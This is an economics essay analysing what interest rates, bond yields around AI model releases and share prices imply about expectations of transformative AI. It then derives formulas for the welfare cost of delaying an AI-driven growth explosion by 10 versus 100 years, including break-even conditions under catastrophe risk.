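Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that long-term real interest rates would rise far above their usual range if investors expected AI to transform the world. People save less when they expect to be richer, which raises interest rates. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, the Ramsey rule gives an interest rate of 2% when consumption grows by 1% a year and 31% when it grows by 30%. People also save less if they think AI might kill everyone, because their savings would then be worthless to them. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate, as would an extra point of pure time preference.

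Low long-term rates would therefore be evidence that investors expected neither outcome soon, but high rates would not show whether they were hopeful or afraid.

Yields on bonds of different lengths could show when investors expect the growth explosion. A bond's yield is roughly the average of the yearly interest rates over its life. Suppose investors are certain that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in 20 years. With the same ρ and σ, the yearly rate is 3% until the jump and 31% afterwards, so a 10-year bond yields 3% and a 30-year bond about 12%.

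Real investors are uncertain, which makes the signal much weaker. Suppose they see a 10% chance that the explosion starts in ten years and a 90% chance that it never comes. A bond that pays $1 after 30 years is worth $0.41 today if there is no explosion and almost nothing if there is one. The average is $0.37, which corresponds to a yield of 3.35%, barely above the 3% investors would require if they had ruled out an explosion. Even a 50% chance raises the yield only to 5.3%. In general, a probability q of an outcome that makes the payment worthless to the bond's owner adds −ln(1 − q)/N to the yield on an N-year bond. A low yield is therefore strong evidence that investors are not confident an explosion is coming, but only weak evidence that they have ruled one out.

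### Evidence from bond yields

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. For 14 countries, they measured real rates directly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. They also made a larger set of estimates by subtracting forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. Where forecasters expected consumption to grow one percentage point faster, the 10-year real rate was 0.65 points higher on the first measure and 0.19 points higher on the second.

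Changes over time are more informative than levels because they remove lasting differences between countries. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average across the tests. If the same relationship held during a growth explosion, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to the interest rate, roughly half the increase when σ is 1, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. Expected growth also accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in real rate changes, so other influences on rates could easily hide a modest change in beliefs about AI.

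The evidence that extinction risk raises interest rates is indirect. Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, which found that people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, but the study concerned people's individual risk of death, which differs from the risk of extinction.

The US 10-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues calculated from their historical data that this rate would correspond to average growth of 2.6% over the following decade, though they warned against taking the figure seriously. In the online post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*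 (2023) made a similar argument from a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023. Both arguments show that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but they do not rule out that investors saw a 10% chance of it, which would have added only about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year yield.

Real yields have risen substantially since then. The 10-year yield rose from 2.04% in May 2026 to 2.64% in September (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) and reached 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The 30-year real yield was 3.02% on 20 August. Kotok writes in *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) that investors had not seen 3% on long-term US government bonds for 25 years.

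AI may have contributed to the increase, but the yields alone can't show how much. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found that most of the rise in 10-year yields between February and September was in real yields, so higher expected inflation explains little of it. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that in three models, higher expected short-term interest rates account for much of the year's rise. Investors might expect higher short-term rates because they expect faster growth or because they expect the US central bank to be stricter about inflation.

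If expected growth explained the whole rise in the 10-year yield since 2022, then with σ = 1, investors would have raised their forecasts of annual growth by 1.3 percentage points, a large change by historical standards but far short of explosive growth. If the rise in the 30-year yield instead came entirely from a new belief that AI might cause explosive growth or extinction, investors would have to put the chance at about one in three. The rise in yields is therefore consistent with either slightly faster growth or a substantial chance of upheaval. As of July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), which follows several economic indicators, found no decisive evidence that an AI transformation had begun.

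### What happens when labs release new models

Economists can study how bond yields move when investors learn something about AI, rather than interpreting the level of interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it. Many of these periods overlap because 16 of the dates fell in 2025, so they used a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases. To check whether chance could explain the results, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

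Yields fell around the model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

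Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the releases in the first group. The evidence is stronger here, with probabilities of 0.7% for the shorter period and 4% for the longer one. The basic theory predicts the opposite, because news of faster progress should make investors expect either faster growth or earlier extinction, and both should raise yields.

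One interpretation is that investors came to expect slower growth or to think that extreme outcomes, meaning human extinction or the end of scarcity, were less likely. In a simple model with a single representative investor and a σ of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these effects add up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Andrews and Farboodi consider such large changes surprising and the model's assumptions implausible, so they examine other explanations.

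Good news about AI could lead workers to save more because they fear for their wages, and wealthy shareholders might save much of what they gain. It could also make US government bonds safer by improving the government's finances, but the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the releases, which counts against this explanation. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* attributes about half of the fall in yields to a lower term premium, the extra return that investors demand for lending over a long period. That fits a greater desire for safe assets at least as well as it fits pessimism about growth.

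In the first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi favoured the pessimistic interpretation. That version covered 15 release events in 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and found an average fall of just over 0.12 percentage points within 15 trading days of a release. It used simple averages and did not separate releases by the news they brought. The 2026 version excludes DeepSeek from its main sample and presents lower expected growth as one of several explanations.

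The effect is small compared with ordinary movements in the bond market. In November 2026 the 10-year real yield rose by 0.29 percentage points in ten days, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Thirty falls of 0.1 points would add up to three points, yet real yields are higher than they were in 2022. Either the falls faded after six weeks or something stronger pushed yields up. The study is fairly good evidence that bond investors respond to news about AI, but it doesn't show whether they expect AI to raise growth.

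### Models in which rates barely rise

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to the people who buy bonds. Chow and colleagues describe two cases in which it might not. People might care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so growth that everyone shares would give nobody a reason to save less. Or new products might keep extra spending as worthwhile as it is today. Expected extinction would still raise interest rates in both cases.

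Interest rates also depend on who gets the income from AI. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has published two models that give opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca assumes that AI will take over most work and that its earnings will go to households in proportion to the wealth they own when it arrives. Capital then offers a claim on those future earnings as well as an ordinary return. Households compete to own it, even at a lower ordinary return, and will lend their money only at a high interest rate. In the model, one-year rates rise to between 10% and 16% before AI has changed the economy, compared with about 3% without this competition.

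In Maresca's second model, the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The summary in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) adds that the equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. Many workers in this model cannot invest in risky assets, so when they expect AI to reduce their wages, they put more money into safe savings, which lowers the safe interest rate. Their saving determines that rate, so it falls when they expect to become poorer, even though the economy as a whole grows richer.

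Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca's view that the two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". The models differ mainly in whether ordinary savers can buy a stake in the AI economy. If they can, they compete for it and rates rise. Otherwise, they move into safe assets and rates fall. Some savers could have access while others don't, so the two effects might partly cancel out.

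It is also hard to say what "the market rate" is in the second model. A benefit of 100 that arrives ten years late keeps nearly all its value when discounted at a safe rate close to zero, but is worth only 16 when discounted at the 20% return that shareholders expect. Both rates come from the same economy, and neither measures how much society values the benefit.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, find a much smaller increase in interest rates than the Ramsey rule would suggest. They start from what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spend on data centres and other capital. This spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and the companies expected it to roughly double in 2026. To justify the further spending planned for 2027, productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold. The model also allows for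 more jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance each year for two years and about a 4% chance each year after 2030.

Expected long-run growth in this model is about 7% a year. Under the Ramsey rule with a σ of 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 7% would raise the interest rate by five percentage points. In the model, the safe rate rises by only about half a point and the premium on shares by about three points.

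The difference comes from uncertainty. In a simpler economy, consumption might have a 4% chance of jumping 2.7-fold each year and otherwise stay the same. Expected growth is then 6.8% a year, but the jumps add only 2.6 percentage points to the one-year interest rate when σ is 1, because in the other 96% of cases nobody has become richer and a safe dollar is as useful as before. Wachter and Wachter also assume a strong aversion to risk, which makes safe savings more attractive and reduces the increase further. Their result means a moderate interest rate can coexist with very fast expected growth, as long as most of that growth depends on unlikely booms.

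### Share prices and the cost of a pause

Share prices seem to give a more direct estimate, because they would fall if governments announced a pause and investors expected lower profits. In 2026 a private investor modelled a pause that begins in 2028, lasts two years and slows AI progress by a factor of five. In the median case, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, immediately falls by 28% and is still down 18% a year later. Large cloud companies lose 34%, chip makers 56% and the leading AI labs 69%. The investor also predicts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with the pause and 11% without it.

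The investor calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary, including the one that growth would otherwise rise gradually to 30% by 2040. With different assumptions about how much the economy depends on AI, and how much AI depends on training new models, the initial fall in the S&P 500 ranges from 19% to 36%.

The length of the pause has little effect. A one-year pause reduces the index by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. In the model, regulation after the pause halves the pace of AI progress, which accounts for much of the long-run loss. Yearly revenue from AI in 2040 is $201 trillion without a pause and $26 trillion with one. A two-year delay alone would have left it at $101 trillion, the 2038 figure without a pause. The fall in share prices therefore reflects a lasting slowdown as well as a delay.

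Even a perfect forecast of share prices would not measure how much society would lose from a delay. A share is a claim on one company's future profits, which exclude much of the benefit that consumers receive from a new technology through lower prices and better products. On the other hand, some of the profit that shareholders lose in a pause may be income that workers or rival companies keep. Chow and colleagues add that the company that develops transformative AI might not have publicly traded shares, might have promised to give away its largest profits, or might lose them to a government that takes it over.

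Share prices also depend on the interest rate that investors use to discount profits. If dividends grow as fast as consumption, a share is worth roughly 1/(r − g) times its yearly dividend. The Ramsey rule turns this into

1/(ρ + (σ − 1)g).

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1.5, a share is worth 50 times its dividend when growth is 2% but only about six times its dividend when growth is 30%. Future profits are much larger at 30% growth, but investors discount them so heavily that the share price is lower. A pause that replaced 30% growth with 2% growth would raise share prices eightfold while making almost everyone poorer. If σ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices instead, so whether a pause raises or lowers them depends on σ, even when everyone agrees that the pause makes people poorer.

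Share prices can also rise because investors calm down, even though the pause has become no less harmful to society. In the investor's model, the S&P 500 makes a partial recovery of about ten percentage points within a year, partly because the model assumes that frightened investors initially sell too much. The people who buy and sell shares are also all alive today, whereas most of the people affected by a 100-year delay have not been born.

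### Each delay has its own interest rate

The interest rate cannot be the same for both delays, because it depends on growth, which each delay changes. The table shows the average yearly rate for money due after 10, 30 and 100 years, if investors know when the explosion will begin. It uses the values from the start of this section, with ρ at 1%, σ at 1, and consumption growth of 2% before the explosion and 30% afterwards.

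| Start of the explosion | Money due in 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| In 10 years | 3% | 22% | 28% |
| In 100 years | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The 10-year real yield in December 2026, about 2.9%, is close to the 3% in the bottom row. Using it for a whole century would be reasonable for the 100-year delay, in which growth stays at 2% throughout, but badly wrong for the 10-year delay, in which people are enormously richer for the last 90 years. Using the 31% rate instead would not fix this, because it would undervalue the explosion itself. Market yields also don't provide a separate rate for each case. Investors in 2026 don't know whether there will be a pause, so the yields they accept already reflect both possibilities.

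An analyst can't infer ρ from yields either. If expected growth is 2% and there is no uncertainty, a real rate of 2.9% implies that ρ is 0.9% when σ is 1, but slightly below zero when σ is 1.5. Beliefs about extinction and demand for safe assets would change both values of ρ. An analyst comparing the two delays therefore has to choose ρ and σ on other grounds.

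## Calculating the cost of 10 and 100 years of delay

Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much of AI's benefits the world would lose for each year that it stopped or slowed frontier development. For economic growth, leaving risk aside, most of the answer depends on the delay rate, δ, which is the share of the explosion's remaining value that each year of waiting removes. Because less value remains each year, the loss from one more year of delay also shrinks at the yearly rate δ. If δ is 2%, a 10-year delay loses 18% of the explosion's value and a 100-year delay loses 86%, which is 4.8 times as much.

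### Deriving the loss formula

The formula assumes that the explosion multiplies whatever economy it starts from. If an explosion starting now would make people ten times richer within 13 years, one starting in a century would also make them ten times richer within 13 years, but from a higher starting point.

During the wait, consumption grows at the baseline rate g, so after T years it is e^(gT) times today's level. (This expression assumes continuous compounding, which keeps the formulas short and changes the results only slightly.) On the day the explosion starts, it is worth K years of consumption at that day's level, where K covers all the later benefits. K is the same for every start date, because the explosion multiplies a rich economy by as much as a poor one. So an explosion that starts after T years is worth K × e^(gT) years of today's consumption on the day it starts. Discounting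 that over the wait at the interest rate r means multiplying it by e^(−rT), which gives a present value of

K × e^(−(r − g)T).

An immediate explosion is worth K. The delay therefore preserves a share e^(−δT) of the value, where δ = r − g, and loses a share of

1 − e^(−δT).

Both r and g are pre-explosion rates. Interest rates would probably be much higher once the explosion began, but this affects only K, which cancels out of the share.

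For example, let r be 4%, g be 2%, and K be 50. With consumption of 100 a year today, an immediate explosion is worth 5,000. After a 10-year delay, consumption is 122 and the explosion is worth 6,107 on the day it starts, or 4,094 today. After a 100-year delay, consumption is 739 and the explosion is worth 36,945 on the day it starts, but discounting over the 100 years reduces that to 677 today.

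Substituting the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + σg, gives the delay rate in terms of welfare:

δ = ρ + (σ − 1)g.

Pure time preference reduces the value of a later explosion by ρ each year. Growth during the wait has two opposite effects. People are richer when the explosion comes, so an extra dollar is worth less to them, which reduces the value by σg a year. But the economy is also larger, so the explosion adds more dollars, which raises the value by g a year. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel and δ equals ρ. *We should value income doublings equally across time* gives an example from charity evaluation. With a σ of 1, doubling someone's income ten years from now counts the same as doubling it today. With a σ of about 1.6, the later doubling counts about 20% less, only because the person will be richer by then.

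The welfare calculation doesn't use an interest rate. If everyone's consumption is k times higher both with and without the explosion, the welfare difference between the two futures is multiplied by k^(1 − σ). After T years of growth at rate g, k is e^(gT), and discounting at ρ then gives the same formula. This derivation holds for very large gains as well as small ones.

The formula for δ has appeared before under other names. Fries (2020), in *Non-Linear Discounting and Default Compensation*, calls it the "growth adjusted social discount rate". Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, derives a more general version for climate damage, which also tends to grow with the economy.

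### Losses at 10 and 100 years

The last column of the table shows how much the tenth decade of waiting adds to the loss.

| Delay rate (δ) | Loss from a 10-year delay | Loss from a 100-year delay | Ratio | Loss in the tenth decade alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 9.6 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 6.6 | 3.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 86% | 4.8 | 3.0% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | 3.7 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 39% | 99% | 2.5 | 0.4% |

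The first decade of delay costs about two and a half times as much as the tenth when δ is 1%, 15 times as much when δ is 3%, and 90 times as much when δ is 5%. As with a fixed sum, the cost of a 100-year delay approaches ten times that of a 10-year delay as δ approaches zero.

These ratios are higher than those for a fixed sum of money discounted at r, because growth makes the delayed explosion larger, which offsets part of the discounting. With an interest rate of 3% and growth of 2%, δ is 1%, so the 100-year delay costs 6.6 times as much as the 10-year delay. For a fixed sum discounted at 3%, the ratio is 3.7.

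Stern's values for ρ and σ give a δ of 0.1%, Nordhaus's give 3%, and Freeman and Groom's give about 0.9%. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models AI and extinction risk with a welfare formula that contains the same (σ − 1)g term. It also shows that steady population growth has the same effect as a lower ρ, because a later benefit reaches more people. Jones assumes a σ of 2, baseline growth of 2% and an effective time preference of 2% after allowing for births and deaths, which together imply a δ of 4%. The losses from 10 and 100 years of delay are then 33% and 98%, a ratio of 3.0.

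At a low discount rate, the formula gives a result close to a published estimate. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, modelled the benefits of extra research spending with a σ of 1 and a discount rate of 0.2%. It estimated that a 50-year lag before the benefits arrived would reduce them by about 10%, and the formula gives 9.5%. At the same rate, a 10-year delay would lose 2% of the benefits and a 100-year delay 18%, so the longer delay would be about nine times as bad.

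The share lost is easier to estimate than the amount lost. The next table gives the amount lost in years of today's consumption, valuing every dollar at what one extra dollar is worth today. It assumes a ρ of 1%, baseline growth of 2%, and growth of 20% once the explosion begins.

| Curvature (σ) | δ | Value of an immediate explosion | Cost of a 10-year delay | Cost of a 100-year delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
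| 1 | 1% | 1,800 | 171 | 1,138 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 | 2% | 82 | 15 | 71 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 3% | 29 | 7 | 27 | 3.7 |

Raising σ from 1 to 2 reduces the cost of a 10-year delay by a factor of 23, but it reduces the ratio between the costs of the 100-year and 10-year delays by less than half. People who disagree about how much great wealth improves lives will therefore disagree far more about the cost of a 10-year delay than about how many times worse a 100-year delay would be.

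Higher baseline growth can also increase the share lost to a delay while reducing the amount lost. When σ is 1.5, raising g from 2% to 5% increases the share lost in a 10-year delay from 18% to 30%. The amount lost falls from 15 to 12 years of consumption because the explosion adds less to an economy already growing at 5%. For a 100-year delay, the amount lost is 89 years of consumption with 1% growth during the wait and 71 with 2% growth. The share is useful for comparing two delays under the same assumptions, but comparisons between different assumptions require the amount.

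### Why discounting cannot reverse the order

As long as δ is positive, each additional year of delay removes a positive share of a positive value. The added cost shrinks each year but never reaches zero, so a 100-year delay always costs more than a 10-year delay.

A more general argument doesn't depend on the formula. If two economies are identical except that the explosion starts after 10 years in one and after 100 in the other, they consume the same amount for the first 10 years. For the next 90, the early starter grows at the explosion rate and the late starter at the baseline rate, so the early starter becomes richer. After year 100 both grow at the explosion rate, and the early starter keeps its lead. The late starter is therefore never richer, and it is poorer in every year after the 10th.

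Discounting multiplies each year's welfare by a weight. Since the early starter has at least as much welfare in every year, its weighted total is higher for any set of positive weights. This holds whether the weights fall quickly or slowly, and even if their rate of decline changes over time, as in official British guidance. A high discount rate can make the difference between the totals very small but can't reverse it.

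A later start can rank above an earlier one only if waiting makes the late starter better off in some years, for instance because its explosion was safer. Waiting can also be worthwhile when it brings information. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied irreversible investments whose costs and benefits change unpredictably. They found that for reasonable values it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Waiting has no such advantage in a calculation that assumes the explosion is certain and beneficial.

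### When the explosion has a different shape

The loss formula applies even if AI doubles output only once and growth then returns to 2%, as long as a later start would also double output. The share lost is the same whether or not an economy that starts late eventually catches up, because K, the value of the explosion relative to the economy it starts from, doesn't depend on the start date.

This assumption fails if consumption has a fixed ceiling. Suppose limited energy or land caps consumption at ten times today's level, and a growth explosion would raise it to that level almost at once. Without an explosion, an economy growing at 2% a year would reach the ceiling after about 115 years. An explosion today would therefore raise consumption tenfold, but one a century from now would raise it by only about 35%.

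With a σ of 1 and a ρ of 1%, a 10-year delay loses 22% of the explosion's value under this ceiling, and a 100-year delay loses 99%. The longer delay therefore loses 4.4 times as much, compared with 6.6 times when the explosion multiplies the economy. Even with no discounting, the ratio is only 5.9, because the explosion has less left to add the later it comes. A higher ceiling brings the result closer to the original formula. If the ceiling is 100 times today's level, the losses are 15% and 85%, a ratio of 5.6. If the ceiling is only three times today's level, the economy reaches it after 55 years even without the explosion, so all delays longer than that lose the same amount.

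The gains from some explosions may be only partly proportional to the size of the economy they start from. Prest accounts for this with β, the percentage by which an effect grows when the economy grows by 1%. The delay rate for a small benefit is then ρ + (σ − β)g. A fixed sum has a β of 0, which gives the full interest rate, and a fully proportional benefit has a β of 1. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1.5 and g is 2%, the delay rate is 4% for a fixed sum, 3% for a β of one half and 2% for a fully proportional benefit. The right value for AI depends on why the benefit would grow. A larger stock of factories and computers would let a later explosion start from a larger base, but a cap on natural resources would leave less room for further growth.

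#### Growth above the interest rate

If the explosion raises growth to 20% and an analyst keeps discounting at 4%, K becomes infinite. Both delays then have infinite money totals, so the totals can't show which delay is worse.

Stopping the calculation at some distant date gives finite totals, but the last few years make up most of them. A 10-year delay then appears to lose more than 80% of the value and a 100-year delay nearly all of it, so the 100-year delay looks only about 1.2 times as bad. The ratio is this low because the calculation counts a very rich person's dollar almost as much as a poor person's.

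Measuring welfare solves the problem when σ is 1 or more and ρ is positive. With a σ of 1.5 and the other values from the second table, an immediate explosion is worth 82 years of today's consumption at 20% growth, 88 years at 30%, and 100 years if consumption becomes infinite at once. In all three cases, a 10-year delay loses 18% of that value and a 100-year delay loses 86%. If σ is well below 1, welfare totals can also be infinite, but the shorter delay is still better by the year-by-year argument.

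#### A negative delay rate

The delay rate, δ, is negative if σ is below 1 and ρ is small enough. For example, δ is −1% if σ is 0.5, ρ is zero and growth is 2%. Rapid population growth could also make δ negative. When δ is negative, the formula seems to imply that the explosion becomes more valuable the longer people wait for it.

That conclusion is wrong because K is infinite again. A lasting gain whose discounted value rises every year has no finite total, and a share of an infinite total is meaningless. Fries notes a related objection, that negative discount rates may require unlimited sacrifice from people alive now.

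The totals become finite only if growth or the future ends. Growth can hardly continue at today's rate for very long. The blog Cold Takes argues that we can't reasonably expect 8,200 more years of 2% growth, because that could require several economies the size of today's world economy per atom.

Suppose instead that the future ends after 200 years, δ is −1%, and the explosion raises consumption by a fixed percentage. A 10-year delay then loses 1.6% of the value, and a 100-year delay loses 27%. The longer delay is still worse, now by a factor of 16, because later years of waiting lose more value than early ones. With a horizon of 1,000 years, both delays lose a tiny share of the value, but the ratio is still 16.

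### Clancy's trillion-dollar estimate

Clancy's *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation. It estimates the value of raising growth in US income per person from 2% to 2.1% for one year, after which growth returns to 2%. The economy stays 0.1% larger than it would have been, so the gain is proportional to the size of the economy.

US output per person is about $90,000, so a 0.1% gain is worth $90 per person a year, or $30.6 billion for 340 million people. The average American is about 40 and might work for another 25 years, which brings the total to $765 billion. Clancy then assumes that medical progress speeds up by the same proportion. Life expectancy usually rises by about 0.1 years each year, so a 5% faster year adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days. At the low end of official US estimates, a year of life is worth $282,000. That makes the extra days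 worth $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in all, and brings the total gain to about $1.2 trillion.

Clancy notes that this rough version leaves out population change, the growth of the $90 as the economy grows, people not yet born, and discounting. Some of these omissions make the estimate too low and others make it too high. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026) presents a fuller model that includes all four factors. It compares two paths over 300 years and calculates the immediate cash payment that people would value as much as the policy. With its default settings, the model also gives $1.2 trillion, so the omissions must roughly cancel out.

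The omissions matter much more for a delay. The rough version counts income only until today's average worker retires. If the boost came 10 years late, it would provide 15 years of extra income instead of 25, a loss of 40%, and if it came 100 years late, it would provide none. By this calculation, the 100-year delay would be only 2.5 times as bad as the 10-year delay, and no worse than a delay of 25 years.

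Including growth, future people and discounting gives a different answer. If the extra income grows at 2% forever and the interest rate is 4%, its present value is $30.6 billion divided by 0.02 (the interest rate minus the growth rate), or $1.53 trillion. Delaying the boost by 10 years costs $277 billion. Delaying it by 100 years costs $1.32 trillion, which is 4.8 times as much, as in the first table.

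Clancy's arithmetic also gives a rough estimate of the cost of stopping progress altogether. A year with no growth in income or life expectancy would lose 20 times as much as the boost adds, or about $25 trillion for the United States alone. A pause on AI would block only part of that progress, but it might also postpone an explosion in growth far larger than ordinary growth. The method can't measure the value of such an explosion because it counts each extra dollar as equally valuable, which is a reasonable approximation for someone who gains $90 a year but not for someone whose income rises fivefold.

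### Common errors

#### Discounting at r and ignoring g

With an interest rate of 4% and growth of 2%, discounting a proportional benefit at the full 4% gives a loss of 33% for the 10-year delay and 98% for the 100-year delay. The correct figures are 18% and 86%. The mistake overstates both losses and reduces the ratio between them from 4.8 to 3.0.

Joshi's comparison shows that two correct discount rates can seem to conflict. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, assumes growth of 3% and a σ of 1.59. With these values, the Ramsey rule adds 4.8 percentage points to the discount rate because incomes are rising, but GiveWell adds only 1.7. The difference of about three points is the growth rate, g, and it arises because the Ramsey figure applies to fixed sums while GiveWell's applies to percentage increases in income. Subtracting growth from GiveWell's rate would therefore be a mistake, because it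 has already been subtracted once.

Uncertainty about growth can lead to a similar mistake. Prest argues that analysts often raise the discount rate because a benefit is risky, but forget that the same uncertainty raises the benefit's expected size. Suppose average growth over the century has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, with a ρ of 1% and a σ of 1.5. By Prest's formulas, the discount rate for a proportional benefit 100 years away rises from 4% to about 4.4%. If we adjust only the discount rate, 9% of the explosion's value remains after a 100-year delay. If we also adjust the expected benefit, 15% remains, slightly more than the 13.5% that remains when growth is certain.

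#### Mixing money with welfare

Discounting money at ρ, which is a discount rate for utility, leaves out the growth term in the Ramsey rule. If ρ is 1% and baseline growth is 2%, the money value of a proportional benefit grows faster than the discount reduces it, so a 100-year delay wrongly appears to make the growth explosion 2.7 times as valuable.

Discounting welfare at the interest rate r makes the opposite mistake, because it adjusts for rising wealth twice. With a σ of 1 and a ρ of 1%, the correct losses are 9.5% for a 10-year delay and 63% for a 100-year delay. Using an interest rate of 3% instead gives 26% and 95%.

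#### Counting the delayed gain as lost forever

Krier (2026), who writes on AI policy, responded to Clancy's essay by warning that a pause would lose "enormous cumulative value". People do miss years of benefit, and if growth would have been permanently faster, the delayed economy also never catches up. But a delay loses only part of the explosion's value. With a σ of 1.5 and the other values from the second table, an explosion worth 82 years of today's consumption is still worth 67 after a 10-year delay, so the delay costs 15 years of today's consumption. Krier also mentions deaths from delayed medical advances, which need separate treatment because a later cure can't help someone who has already died.

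Some estimates, including the private investor's model of a two-year pause, also count a lasting slowdown after the pause. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, which presents that model, puts the AI revenue lost by 2040 at a present value of $112 trillion, or about $543 trillion without discounting. If revenue had only stayed at its 2027 level for two years and then followed its original path two years late, the undiscounted loss would have been about $342 trillion.

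## Adding catastrophe risk: when the longer delay is better

A 100-year delay can be better than a 10-year delay if the extra 90 years make the explosion much safer. The shorter delay has been better in every calculation so far because they all assumed that the explosion would go well. Many supporters of a pause hope that more time would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Launch risk, p, is the probability that starting the explosion causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. Safety progress, s, is the proportion by which launch risk falls each year during the delay. The background hazard, h, is the yearly probability that another cause, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation during the delay.

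### The break-even condition

Suppose a planner values the explosion far more than all the years before it. An explosion T years from now is worth something only if civilisation survives the wait, which has a probability of e^(−hT), and then survives the launch, which has a probability of 1 − p(T). Delay also reduces the explosion's value at the rate δ. Its expected value today is therefore

K × (1 − p(T)) × e^(−(δ + h)T),

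where K is the value of an immediate explosion that goes well. Background hazard has the same effect as a higher delay rate. K is the same for both delays, so the 100-year delay is better if

(1 − p(100)) × e^(−100(δ + h)) > (1 − p(10)) × e^(−10(δ + h)).

Taking logarithms gives the break-even condition:

90(δ + h) < ln[(1 − p(100))/(1 − p(10))].

The left side is the loss from waiting 90 more years, and the right side is the gain from a higher chance of a successful launch. If launch risk is 50% after 10 years and 1% after 100, the chance of success rises from 50% to 99%. The logarithm of the ratio of 99% to 50% is 0.68, so δ + h must be below 0.76% a year for the longer delay to be better. If launch risk falls from 90% to 10%, the chance of success rises ninefold and the limit is 2.4% a year.

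The limit on δ + h depends on the ratio of the chance of success after the longer delay to the chance after the shorter one. Cutting launch risk from 10% to zero raises the chance of success by a ninth, which justifies 90 more years of waiting only if δ + h is below 0.12%. The next table shows how high the launch risk after 10 years must be for this planner to prefer waiting 100 years for a completely safe launch.

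| δ + h | Launch risk after 10 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.6% |
| 0.5% | 36% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 2% | 83% |
| 3% | 93% |
| 5% | 99% |

When δ is 2% or 3%, the longer delay is better only if a launch after 10 years would almost certainly end in catastrophe. A modest risk is enough when δ is close to zero, which is the case Nick Bostrom starts from in his 2003 argument that safety matters far more than speed.

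This planner places almost no value on ordinary life, and so would accept a 99% risk of catastrophe at launch rather than never launch the explosion. Most people would be more cautious, and their break-even point can be very different.

### When to stop waiting

The best delay may be neither 10 nor 100 years. For the same planner, one more year of waiting costs a share δ + h of the explosion's expected value. It also reduces launch risk by sp, which raises the chance of success by a proportion sp/(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as this gain exceeds the cost. The two are equal when

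p = (δ + h)/(δ + h + s),

and the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to that level.

The structure of this rule comes from a 2021 online model of when to deploy superintelligent AI. The model maximises only the probability that humanity survives and achieves its potential, so δ is zero. If launch risk falls by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1%, the best time to launch is when launch risk reaches 1%.

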